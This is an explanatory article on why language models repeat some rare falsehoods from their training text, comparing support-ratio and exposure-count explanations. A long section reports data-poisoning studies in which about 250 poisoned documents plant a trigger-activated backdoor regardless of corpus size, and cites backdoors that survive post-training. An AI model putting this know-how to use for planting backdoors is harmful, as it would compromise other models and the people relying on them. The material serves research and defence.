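# How rare falsehoods in pretraining data shape what language models assert

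## How a false sentence in the training text affects a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly collected from the web, adjusting the network until it predicts that writing well. In this writing, some false claims appear on tens of thousands of pages, some in a few dozen documents, and some only once. The trained model repeats some of these claims when a user asks about the subject but never repeats others, and researchers disagree about why.

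### Predicting the next token

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training program then looks up the token that actually follows and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The average of these numbers over the text is the cross-entropy loss:

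L = average of −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

That formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so a sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia produces a training signal of the same form as one naming Canberra.

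*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the standard result that the predictions with the lowest possible loss are the text's own conditional probabilities. The loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and this divergence is zero only when the two sets are the same. For a finite corpus, Izzo (2026) shows in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that the conditional probability of a token after a string is the number of times the string occurs with that token after it, divided by the number of times the string occurs. A model is frequency matching if it gives each answer the probability with which that answer follows the question in the training text.

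### One question, a hundred passages

Suppose that 100 passages in the corpus put the same question in the same words. Ninety give the true answer and ten give one particular false answer. Write q for the probability the model puts on the true answer, and let the false one have the rest. The average loss on the answer is then

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.9, where the loss is 0.325. Raising q to 0.99 puts more probability on the truth but increases the loss to 0.470, because the loss on each of the ten false passages is then 4.6. At q = 1 the loss is infinite. So a model that gave the truth a probability of 1 would predict this text worse than one that gave the falsehood a probability of 10%.

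Models commonly turn probabilities into an answer by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability, so one reply in ten is false, and a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the false answer at least once. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely answer, so every reply is true and the ten false passages don't affect the replies. If the proportions are reversed, greedy decoding gives the false answer every time. Near an even split, going from 51 true passages to 49 changes every greedy reply from true to false, while sampling barely changes. Real systems choose token by token, which complicates the picture for long answers. Experiments on the same model can seem to conflict because it may answer falsely 10% of the time under sampling but never under greedy decoding.

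Real passages don't share their wording, and no network has room to store a separate count for every string in its training data. Izzo measured how closely real models match the count in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. He compared the probabilities using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. His test strings covered both common and rare text. For a fifth of them, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match, and larger models generally matched more closely.

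Many of the misses were strings that occurred only once or twice, where the model gave the recorded continuation almost no probability. Izzo attributes much of this to the low count, since one observation is weak evidence of how a sentence might have continued. A model will therefore not necessarily repeat a false sentence that appears once in its training text, even though pure counting would give the recorded continuation a probability of 1.

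Other misses were strings that occurred at least ten thousand times but with many different continuations. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) offer an explanation in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. In their analysis, probabilities spread evenly over k tokens take about k times the storage capacity of a single certain token, and early in training the model learns them at roughly 1/k the speed. They measure spread by the exponential of the entropy, which is 1 for a single certain answer. The 90/10 split has a spread of only 1.4, so a disagreement between two answers should be fairly easy to learn, while questions with dozens of answers in circulation should be hard.

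*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) continued the pretraining of several models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. For comparison, the same models were also trained on one version per person. When GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on one version, its confidence in its answer rose steadily from layer to layer. When it was trained on both, it became less certain in its last few layers, as probability moved onto competing answers. The other models behaved in the same way. Frequency matching predicts this uncertainty when two answers are equally common, but the uncertainty alone doesn't show that the split was even.

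### Three measures of "rare"

A claim's exposure count is the number of training documents or passages that state it. Its corpus share is the fraction of the training corpus that those documents make up, measured in documents or tokens. Its support ratio is the number of documents that support the claim divided by the number that either support or reject it.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated counts and ratios for twelve disputed medical claims in public training corpora. For each claim, they searched for documents containing both of its keywords, took up to 100 where the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, and had GPT-4o label each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. Two of the claims show how much the two measures can diverge. The corpus shares below are rough estimates that assume 1,000 tokens per document.

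| Claim | Corpus | Exposure count | Corpus share | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | C4 (0.15 trillion tokens) | about 45 | about 0.00003% | 95% |
| Vaccines cause autism | Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens) | about 46,000 | about 0.002% | 31% |

The magnet claim is very rare by exposure count and by corpus share, but it is close to unanimous by support ratio because C4 contains almost no competing text, that is, training text that gives a different answer to the same question. A thousand times as many documents support the vaccine claim, but it is still the minority position because roughly 100,000 others reject it. These figures are extrapolated from small samples, but the gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain.

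A model that matched frequencies perfectly would respond only to the support ratio, so 45 documents would have the same effect as 45 million with the same proportions. Real networks have limited capacity and see each passage a limited number of times, so the exposure count may matter too.

### Copied errors and invented ones

A model can give a false answer even if its training text contains no false sentences. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of popular misconceptions, distinguishes two kinds of error using mistakes by GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked to multiply 1241 by 123 (the product is 152,643). It had failed to learn multiplication from its examples, and a better fit to the training text would have fixed the mistake. When asked about knuckle cracking, it answered with a warning about arthritis. People write this false claim,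 so a better fit to the text makes the answer more likely. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood, a false answer that the model gives because its training text contains it.

A hallucination, in the narrow sense, is a plausible false statement that appears in no training document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A model trained on any large corpus learns that a day and a month follow the word "birthday". If the corpus doesn't establish a person's birthday, the model spreads probability over hundreds of dates, nearly all of them wrong. A perfectly truthful corpus would not prevent this, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors from the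 share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, count falsehoods in the training data among the causes of hallucination, so they use the word for both kinds of error. They also distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, from systematic ones, such as arithmetic, which a model can work out from a rule and which there is no statistical reason for a model to get wrong. Some errors are hard to classify. If a model learns a false rule of arithmetic from its training text and applies it to a new sum, no document contains its answer, but the error comes from the documents.

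The remedies differ as well. Deleting false documents works against imitative falsehoods, but if no true text on the subject remains, the model may guess and make the other kind of error instead.

### What a model asserts and what it represents

A model that gives a false answer may still have learned the true one. The 90/10 model answers falsely in a tenth of samples, even though it gives the true answer nine times the probability of the false one. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) therefore scores a model in two ways. It classifies the answer the model writes, and it compares the log-probabilities the model gives to the correct answer and to a specific wrong one. The paper calls this comparison the model's "belief", a convenient label for a preference between two strings.

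A stronger claim would be that a network encodes truth itself in its internal activity. Pretraining might produce such an encoding because falsehoods cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If these fell at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.044% of the time, but the observed figure was 0.09%, twice as high. A network that tracks whether the current page is reliable can therefore predict the rest of the page better. Training to reduce loss would then favor a representation of truth, even in a model that completes an unreliable page with more falsehoods.

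It is harder to say whether networks end up tracking truth or only what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which obviously true or false examples ("The Renaissance began in Japan") are followed by surprising ones, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between the two criteria, with no steady progress towards truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers implanted with synthetic documents, also describes explicit instructions that add a falsehood to a persona without changing the model's beliefs. Most experiments on false training data measure answers or answer probabilities, so their results should be read as evidence of what models assert rather than what they believe.

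### Post-training and scale

People rarely use a model before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. One part of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on examples of good replies, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out. Another part, reinforcement learning, has the model generate answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so the model's probabilities are no longer tied directly to frequencies in text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also damage calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Obscure falsehoods may well escape correction, because a grader has to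 think of a claim before testing for it.

"Scale" refers to both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which developers usually increase together. *The COUNT* (2026), for instance, compares models at fixed ratios of 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, so at each ratio a model ten times larger gets ten times the text. The Pythia models are an exception. All sizes were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come from the number of parameters alone.

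The distinction matters for rare claims. If a corpus grows tenfold with its mixture unchanged, each false claim's exposure count also grows tenfold, but its corpus share and support ratio stay the same. If someone adds the same batch of false documents to larger corpora, the exposure count stays the same and the corpus share shrinks.

### Four views of what decides the matter

There are four competing hypotheses about which false claims reach a model's answers, and each could be partly right. Under the balance view, the support ratio matters most, so a model repeats a claim to the extent that the training text on that question favours it. Under the exposure view, the number of times the model saw the claim matters most, so a few hundred documents could have the same effect in a huge corpus as in a small one. Under the consistency view, scattered mistakes influence a model less than the correct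 answer does, but a single false rule applied throughout can influence it about as much. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this view on mathematical problems. Under the source view, a claim's influence depends on the kind of text it appears in. *Formality is Favored* (2024) examined this by giving models conflicting biographies in different writing styles.

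## The view that the balance of claims decides

The balance view follows almost directly from the training loss. If the view is right, a false claim does limited harm when rebuttals outnumber the pages promoting it, however many there are, but a few dozen pages may be enough to cause harm if nobody has rebutted them. This would explain why a model may repeat an obscure falsehood but not a famous one.

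### Why unrelated text drops out

A language model answering a question about magnets and arthritis selects among the continuations that could follow that question, which don't include unrelated text such as cricket reports. A false claim about magnets should therefore be measured against the other possible answers rather than the whole corpus of trillions of tokens, in which any single claim looks negligible.

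The loss makes this precise. Take the earlier example of ninety true passages and ten false ones, and add M passages on other subjects. The average loss is now

L = [M/(M + 100)] × L_other + [100/(M + 100)] × L_question

If the network can change its answer to this question without affecting anything else, only the second term depends on q, the probability of the true answer. Multiplying that term by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the best q is still 0.9. With a billion unrelated passages, the false ones fall from 10% of the corpus to a millionth of one percent, yet the ideal model still gives the false answer one time in ten. Deleting the ninety true passages would barely change the falsehood's share of the corpus, but the ideal model would then give the false answer every time.

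This reasoning could also explain why roughly the same number of poisoned documents can install a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger string) in models trained on corpora of very different sizes. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so a larger corpus doesn't add examples that compete with the poisoned ones.

Real networks don't quite meet the condition. The weight on the question, 100/(M + 100), shrinks as the corpus grows, so a network with limited capacity gains less from learning any answer to it. Networks also share parameters between related questions. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent facts suppress a model's recall of related but rarer ones. The text that competes with a falsehood may therefore include frequent facts on related subjects as well as direct rebuttals.

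Political opinion offers a rough check on the denominator, because most training text has nothing to do with politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified only about 5% of sampled pretraining documents as leaning left or right. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they computed (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O is the number opposing it. This is the support ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They then gave three families of open models 239 policy statements in many wordings and scored the answers on the same scale. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, so the neutral 95% of documents had not made the models' opinions neutral.

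That figure is not decisive. Each correlation rests on eight issues, and the pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably also correlate strongly with a corpus it wasn't trained on. A high correlation also doesn't show that a model reproduces the frequencies in its data, because the model could exaggerate every imbalance and the correlation would still be high.

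### Twelve disputed medical claims

The most direct evidence on false factual claims comes from Jia and colleagues, who compared their document counts for the twelve medical claims with what models answer. Besides Dolma and C4, they covered a third corpus, the 1.2-trillion-token RedPajama. They matched each corpus with one of three similarly sized models: OLMo Instruct (7 billion parameters) for Dolma, Alpaca (7 billion) for RedPajama and Flan T5 (11 billion) for C4. They also tested LLaMA 3.1 Instruct (8 billion), whose training data is not public, and several models with extra medical training.

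They estimated the total number of documents supporting each claim from a labelled sample by multiplying three numbers: the number of documents containing both keywords, the fraction of scanned documents in which the keywords stood close together, and the fraction of labelled documents that supported the claim. The labelled documents in the last fraction include unclear ones, which the support ratio leaves out.

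| Keywords | Supporting documents, Dolma | Support ratio, Dolma | Support ratio, C4 | Support ratio, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 330 | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride, cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a diet regimen), cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 1,800 | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines, autism | 46,000 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
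| Ivermectin, COVID | 27,000 | 30% | – | 35% |
| Masks, oxygenation | 390 | 29% | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation (removing metals from the body), autism | 990 | 23% | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation, cancer | 780 | 20% | 19% | 0% |
| 5G, COVID | 7,000 | 13% | – | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach sold as a cure), autism | 120 | 6% | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines, microchips | 330 | 4% | 4% | 10% |

There are gaps for C4 because it predates COVID. In Dolma alone, about 140 times as many documents support the vaccine–autism claim as support magnet therapy, but only about 170 documents reject the magnet claim. The vaccine claim would therefore be far more dangerous if raw numbers decided the answers, whereas the magnet claim would be more dangerous if balance did.

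Jia and colleagues asked about each claim directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and with a question that presupposed it ("How does X cause Y?"). One of the researchers classified every answer by hand. On direct questions, the four general models denied the claim in 85% of answers, supported it in 10% and were neutral in 4%. When the question presupposed the claim, they denied it in 54%, supported it in 31% and were neutral in 13%. With four models and twelve claims, supportive answers rose from about five to about fifteen. Among the medically trained models, support rose from 17% on direct questions to 27% on presupposing ones.

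None of the three models with known corpora denied the magnet claim or the fluoride claim, which have the two highest support ratios in Dolma and C4, though Gerson therapy is narrowly ahead of both in RedPajama. Dolma contains about 330 documents supporting the microchip claim, the same number as for the magnet claim, but rebuttals outnumber those documents by more than twenty to one, and every model denied the microchip claim when asked directly. The contrast between these two claims is the study's best single piece of evidence for the balance view. It isn't a clean experiment, because microchips in vaccines also fit badly with everything else a model has learned about vaccines, while magnets easing joint pain sounds like many real treatments.

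### Ratio against count

Jia and colleagues compared the two measures across all twelve claims. They scored each denial 0, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2, and added the scores for the two ways of asking. They then calculated each measure's Spearman correlation with this total, which shows how well the two rankings agree. The correlation was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the number of supporting documents, so claims with more supporting documents were, if anything, endorsed slightly less often in the answers.

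They also split the claims into a top and a bottom half by each measure:

| Model | Measure used to split the claims | Average score, bottom half | Average score, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Support ratio | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| OLMo | Supporting documents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca | Support ratio | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Alpaca | Supporting documents | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The ratio did better than raw counts on every comparison. A plausible reason is that a false claim with many believers also attracts journalists, doctors and fact-checkers, so a claim with many supporting documents often has even more rebuttals.

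But this evidence is weak. With only twelve claims, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.28, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. Each half contains six claims, so the whole difference for OLMo is two points, and changing one answer from denial to support could produce it. Jia and colleagues don't describe either correlation as strong. All the models were small by current standards and had been through post-training, which could have taught them to deny the best-known myths regardless of the balance in their pretraining text.

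The counts include what Jia and colleagues call a "shockingly large fraction" of low-quality and duplicated documents, many of them little more than lists of terms. If a shop selling magnetic bracelets copies one page across two hundred addresses, the corpus gains two hundred supporting documents that all make the same argument. Whether they should count as one or two hundred depends on how much a network learns from exact repetition, which the study didn't test. Jia and colleagues suggest that counting unique documents might predict answers better. Their samples were also too small to rank claims with similar ratios, such as those about ivermectin and masks.

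### A phrase that nobody had contradicted

The balance view's boldest prediction is that a handful of documents should be enough to make a model assert a claim when no other text competes with it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is close to a natural test of this. It sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists.

Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on scientific misconduct, found nearly two dozen papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suggested that it originated in a two-column article from 1959. "Vegetative" is in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so scanning software that read straight across the page would join them. He speculated that a language model had learned the phrase from the bad scan and reproduced it for people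 who used the model to write papers.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) gave several models snippets of the original articles to test whether they would continue them with the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, consistently did, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced the error, and in one version of GPT-3.5 the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The team compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

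The team could show that some models favoured the phrase as a continuation and others did not, but not which documents the models had learned it from. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, and Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* explains that the team could point to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named it in its paper on GPT-3. Nobody knows how many copies of the phrase GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and BERT, so the older models may have been trained on the phrase without retaining it.

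Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so the case also does not prove that models introduced it into the scientific literature. They attribute its appearance in those papers to a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. The two papers may also have become training text, alongside the scans.

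The timing fits the balance view. The first public complaint that Retraction Watch describes, a comment on the website PubPeer, dates from November 2022, two years after GPT-3's release. When OpenAI trained the model, probably almost nothing on the web called the phrase nonsense. However, the snippets used in the test make the phrase a more likely output. It may be the only continuation in the corpus for a sentence from a misread scan, but after an ordinary sentence about how a sample was examined, it competes with millions of mentions of scanning and transmission electron microscopy. The experiment therefore shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would produce it unprompted or whether they would present it as a real technique if someone asked.

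Rebuttals have since accumulated, so on the balance view newer models should gradually stop producing the phrase. Developers could accidentally prevent this with a simple keyword filter, which Snoswell and colleagues note would delete articles exposing the error along with the error itself. Any misspelled or hyphenated copies of the phrase that the filter missed would then remain in the data without rebuttals.

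### Does the text cause the answer?

The evidence so far is correlational. Many people may write down a claim because it sounds plausible, and a model may also produce that claim easily for other reasons. The support ratio would then correlate with the model's answers without causing them.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the causal effect without retraining any models. They tested 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word, on sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in [blank]". For each subject, they counted how many sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books mentioned it together with each possible answer. They then compared the most frequent answer with the second most frequent for each subject and sentence, adjusting for the absolute number of mentions in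 five broad bands. This is close to the contrast the balance view needs, because it measures the effect of being the most frequent answer rather than the second, at a similar number of mentions.

In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, being the leading companion raised an answer's chance of selection by 18.5 percentage points. Leading companions are often correct, but this explains little of the effect, because a hypothetical model that always answered correctly scored only 0.2 on the same measure. Untrained networks scored close to zero. Averaged over 25 retrained copies of BERT, the effect was almost zero for people's occupations and 58 points for the manufacturers of products. In RoBERTa, a related model that the team trained themselves, it was only 5.8 points overall.

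These estimates are causal only if the researchers measured everything that affects both the text and the prediction, an assumption they say nobody can test. The bands are also wide (one runs from 101 to 1,000 shared sentences), so some of the effect of absolute frequency may remain.

A further problem for the balance view is that a sentence can link two things while denying a claim about them, as "vaccines do not cause autism" does. Elazar and colleagues tested models on sentences with altered meanings, such as "Paris is not the capital of [blank]", and the models still tended to favor the word usually associated with the subject. If a model relied entirely on such associations, every rebuttal would strengthen the claim it denied. The microchip result suggests that newer models don't work this way, since they firmly denied the claim when thousands of pages linked vaccines with microchips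 and nearly all of those pages were hostile to it. But the earlier finding is a reason not to assume that one rebuttal always cancels one false page.

Other researchers have changed the training text and retrained the model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, removed from C4 every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the corpus. The new model did much worse than the original on questions with many relevant documents in the full corpus, and about as badly as the original on questions with few. This is good evidence that relevant documents cause correct answers. However, it can't separate the effect of the balance of claims from the effect of their number, because the deletion removed all the text on each question, both right and wrong.

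Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller edits. They took a saved copy of a partly trained model, changed the documents in the next stretch of training data that mentioned both halves of a fact, and reran training on that stretch. Their results support a causal link between such documents and what the model learns, but the documents they could identify did not fully account for its behaviour. A keyword search evidently misses some of the text that teaches a model a fact, and so will a support ratio based on keywords.

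The decisive experiment would keep the false documents fixed and vary only the number of documents contradicting them. None of these studies did that.

### What a ratio leaves out

The simplest version of the view has difficulty explaining the results from the two ways of asking about medical claims. Support tripled when the question took the claim for granted, even though the corpora stayed the same. Flan T5 gave a technical-sounding explanation when asked how vaccines contain microchips, although Jia and colleagues estimate that C4 contains about one document supporting the idea. A defender could reply that the relevant text is whatever follows that wording, and that people who write "how do vaccines contain microchips" mostly believe that they do. This is a fair point about next-token prediction, but it makes the view much harder to test, because each wording of a question would need its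 own ratio.

A plain tally also leaves out when the model saw each document. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight finished models further on false capitals, using 1,000 statements per country. The models then preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, despite the correct text in their pretraining. Style can also affect which claim a model prefers when both are equally common. In *Formality is Favored*, a model that saw equal numbers of conflicting biographies preferred the newspaper version to the one written like a novel in 64% of tests. For mathematical errors, Krestnikov found that it matters whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

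The balance view is hardest to reconcile with the other half of Jia and colleagues' study, which tested whether models understand the abbreviations doctors use in clinical notes. Hardly anyone disputes what these mean, so the support ratio should be high and the models should do well on all of them. Instead, for one large set of abbreviations, accuracy rose with the number of documents that used the abbreviation in the right sense, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. "AVSS", which means "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears with its meaning in only 12 Dolma documents, and OLMo got it wrong. The letters may stand for other things in other documents, which would count as competing text. But the simpler explanation is that 12 documents among 2.3 trillion tokens were too few to learn from, even without competing claims.

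## The view that the number of exposures decides

The exposure view easily explains why OLMo got the abbreviation wrong. On this view, a network learns an association only after training on it a certain number of times. Each exposure strengthens the association slightly. Text on other subjects also changes the parameters, but if those changes mostly don't affect the association, the small gains add up until it appears in the model's answers.

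If this view is right, diluting a few hundred false documents in twenty times as much text does not make a model less likely to assert the falsehoods, because it is still trained on every one of those documents.

This view predicts the opposite of what the balance view does. A model should not repeat an uncontradicted claim if only a handful of documents make it, but should repeat a claim that thousands of documents make even if tens of thousands reject it.

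### The same 250 documents in every corpus

The best evidence for the exposure view comes from experiments on backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their main experiment, the backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger string. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining.

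The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions, and they ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups with three random seeds.

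The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

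The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens and 100 of them to 168,000. Dividing by the size of the corpus gives the shares:

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | yes |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | yes |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0014% | no |
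| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | no |

The bottom row is hard to explain if corpus share decides the outcome. Those 100 documents had no effect, even though they made up about 17 times the share that was enough in the largest corpus. In the same small model, 250 documents did install the backdoor.

The timing also fits the exposure view. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, so every model had processed the same number of them by any given fraction of its training. The backdoors appeared at about the same fraction in models of every size, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents, even though the largest model had by then processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning therefore gets easier as corpora grow, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to insert a poisoned document,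 while the number needed barely changes.

One weakness is that the models grew along with the corpora. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution by the extra text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text hold model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range. The gap between 100 and 250 documents is also too wide to locate the threshold precisely.

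### Spacing, fading and harder behaviours

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a public copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining and trained it for 300 more steps. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poisoned examples and how many each of those batches contained. The trigger had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. A similar-looking string did not cause the switch, so the models had learned the exact trigger.

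The number of exposures did not fully determine the result, because the model needed more poisoned examples in total when batches were dense with them. The team suspects that the number of separate adjustments matters, since the program adjusts the parameters once per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains. Counting exposures is therefore imprecise, although this would rarely matter for documents scattered through a web-sized corpus.

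Next they trained the poisoned models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor, which had worked almost every time, slowly weakened. The pace differed across the three set-ups, and in one the backdoor dropped faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They don't draw a general rule from these three results. Still, the effect shrank while the number of exposures stayed the same, so unrelated text weakens an association more than the simplest version of the view assumes.

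The study did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that a backdoor planted only in pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that with a fixed corpus of 100 billion tokens, it worked more often in larger models.

The number of examples needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The results again depended on the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but models never learned a more complicated behaviour from fewer than 750 examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.

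### When poison was measured as a percentage

Earlier work had described the danger in terms of the share of training data that was poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. They replaced 0.1% of the text with poison designed for one of four purposes. Three of the four kinds of poison still had a measurable effect after post-training. For the simplest, a gibberish trigger like the one above, they repeatedly cut the share by a factor of ten. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, though not below that.

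Zhang and colleagues trained all five model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and number of poisoned tokens always fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. The lowest share with a clear effect corresponds to a million tokens, and the next lower share to 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000, both within that range. The two studies don't match in percentages, since Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model acquired its backdoor at about a sixth of Zhang and colleagues' lowest effective share. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents and tested their models after post-training.

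Poisoning 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 100 million tokens, but 420,000 might be enough if the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the corpus.

### How often an ordinary fact has to appear

Most claims aren't triggers, and researchers had linked frequency to factual recall before these experiments. Besides the retraining test, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* compared existing models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, got 25% right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. However, the counts include documents that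 don't state the fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question, so ten counted documents may include only three or four that state the fact.

Accuracy here climbs gradually, with no sign of a threshold. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted a formula to this kind of climb. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia, counted the sentences that named both halves of each fact, and had the models choose among several possible answers. If n is the number of sentences, the fitted chance of a correct answer is

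p(n) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + n)^α

where α measures how much a model gains from each exposure. For the best model α was 0.120. That gives 12% with no exposures at all, which is roughly what guessing and related facts can achieve, then 34% after 10, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. The formula is too pessimistic about very common facts, on which every model scored at least 79%. A model of nearly the same size but with the older GPT-2 design had an α of 0.098, or 44% after 100 exposures. The text was the same, so an exposure is worth more to some networks than to others.

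A gradual average doesn't rule out thresholds for individual facts. If one fact takes five exposures to learn and another takes five thousand, a model could learn each one abruptly and the average over thousands of facts would still be smooth.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found something closer to a threshold inside the network. They took relations such as the one between a country and its largest city, and asked whether a single linear formula could turn the network's internal representation of the subject, s, into its representation of the answer, o:

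o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b had to be the same for every subject in the relation. The team estimated them from eight examples and then used the formula to edit the network's activity, for instance to change the model's output for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. They called a relation almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

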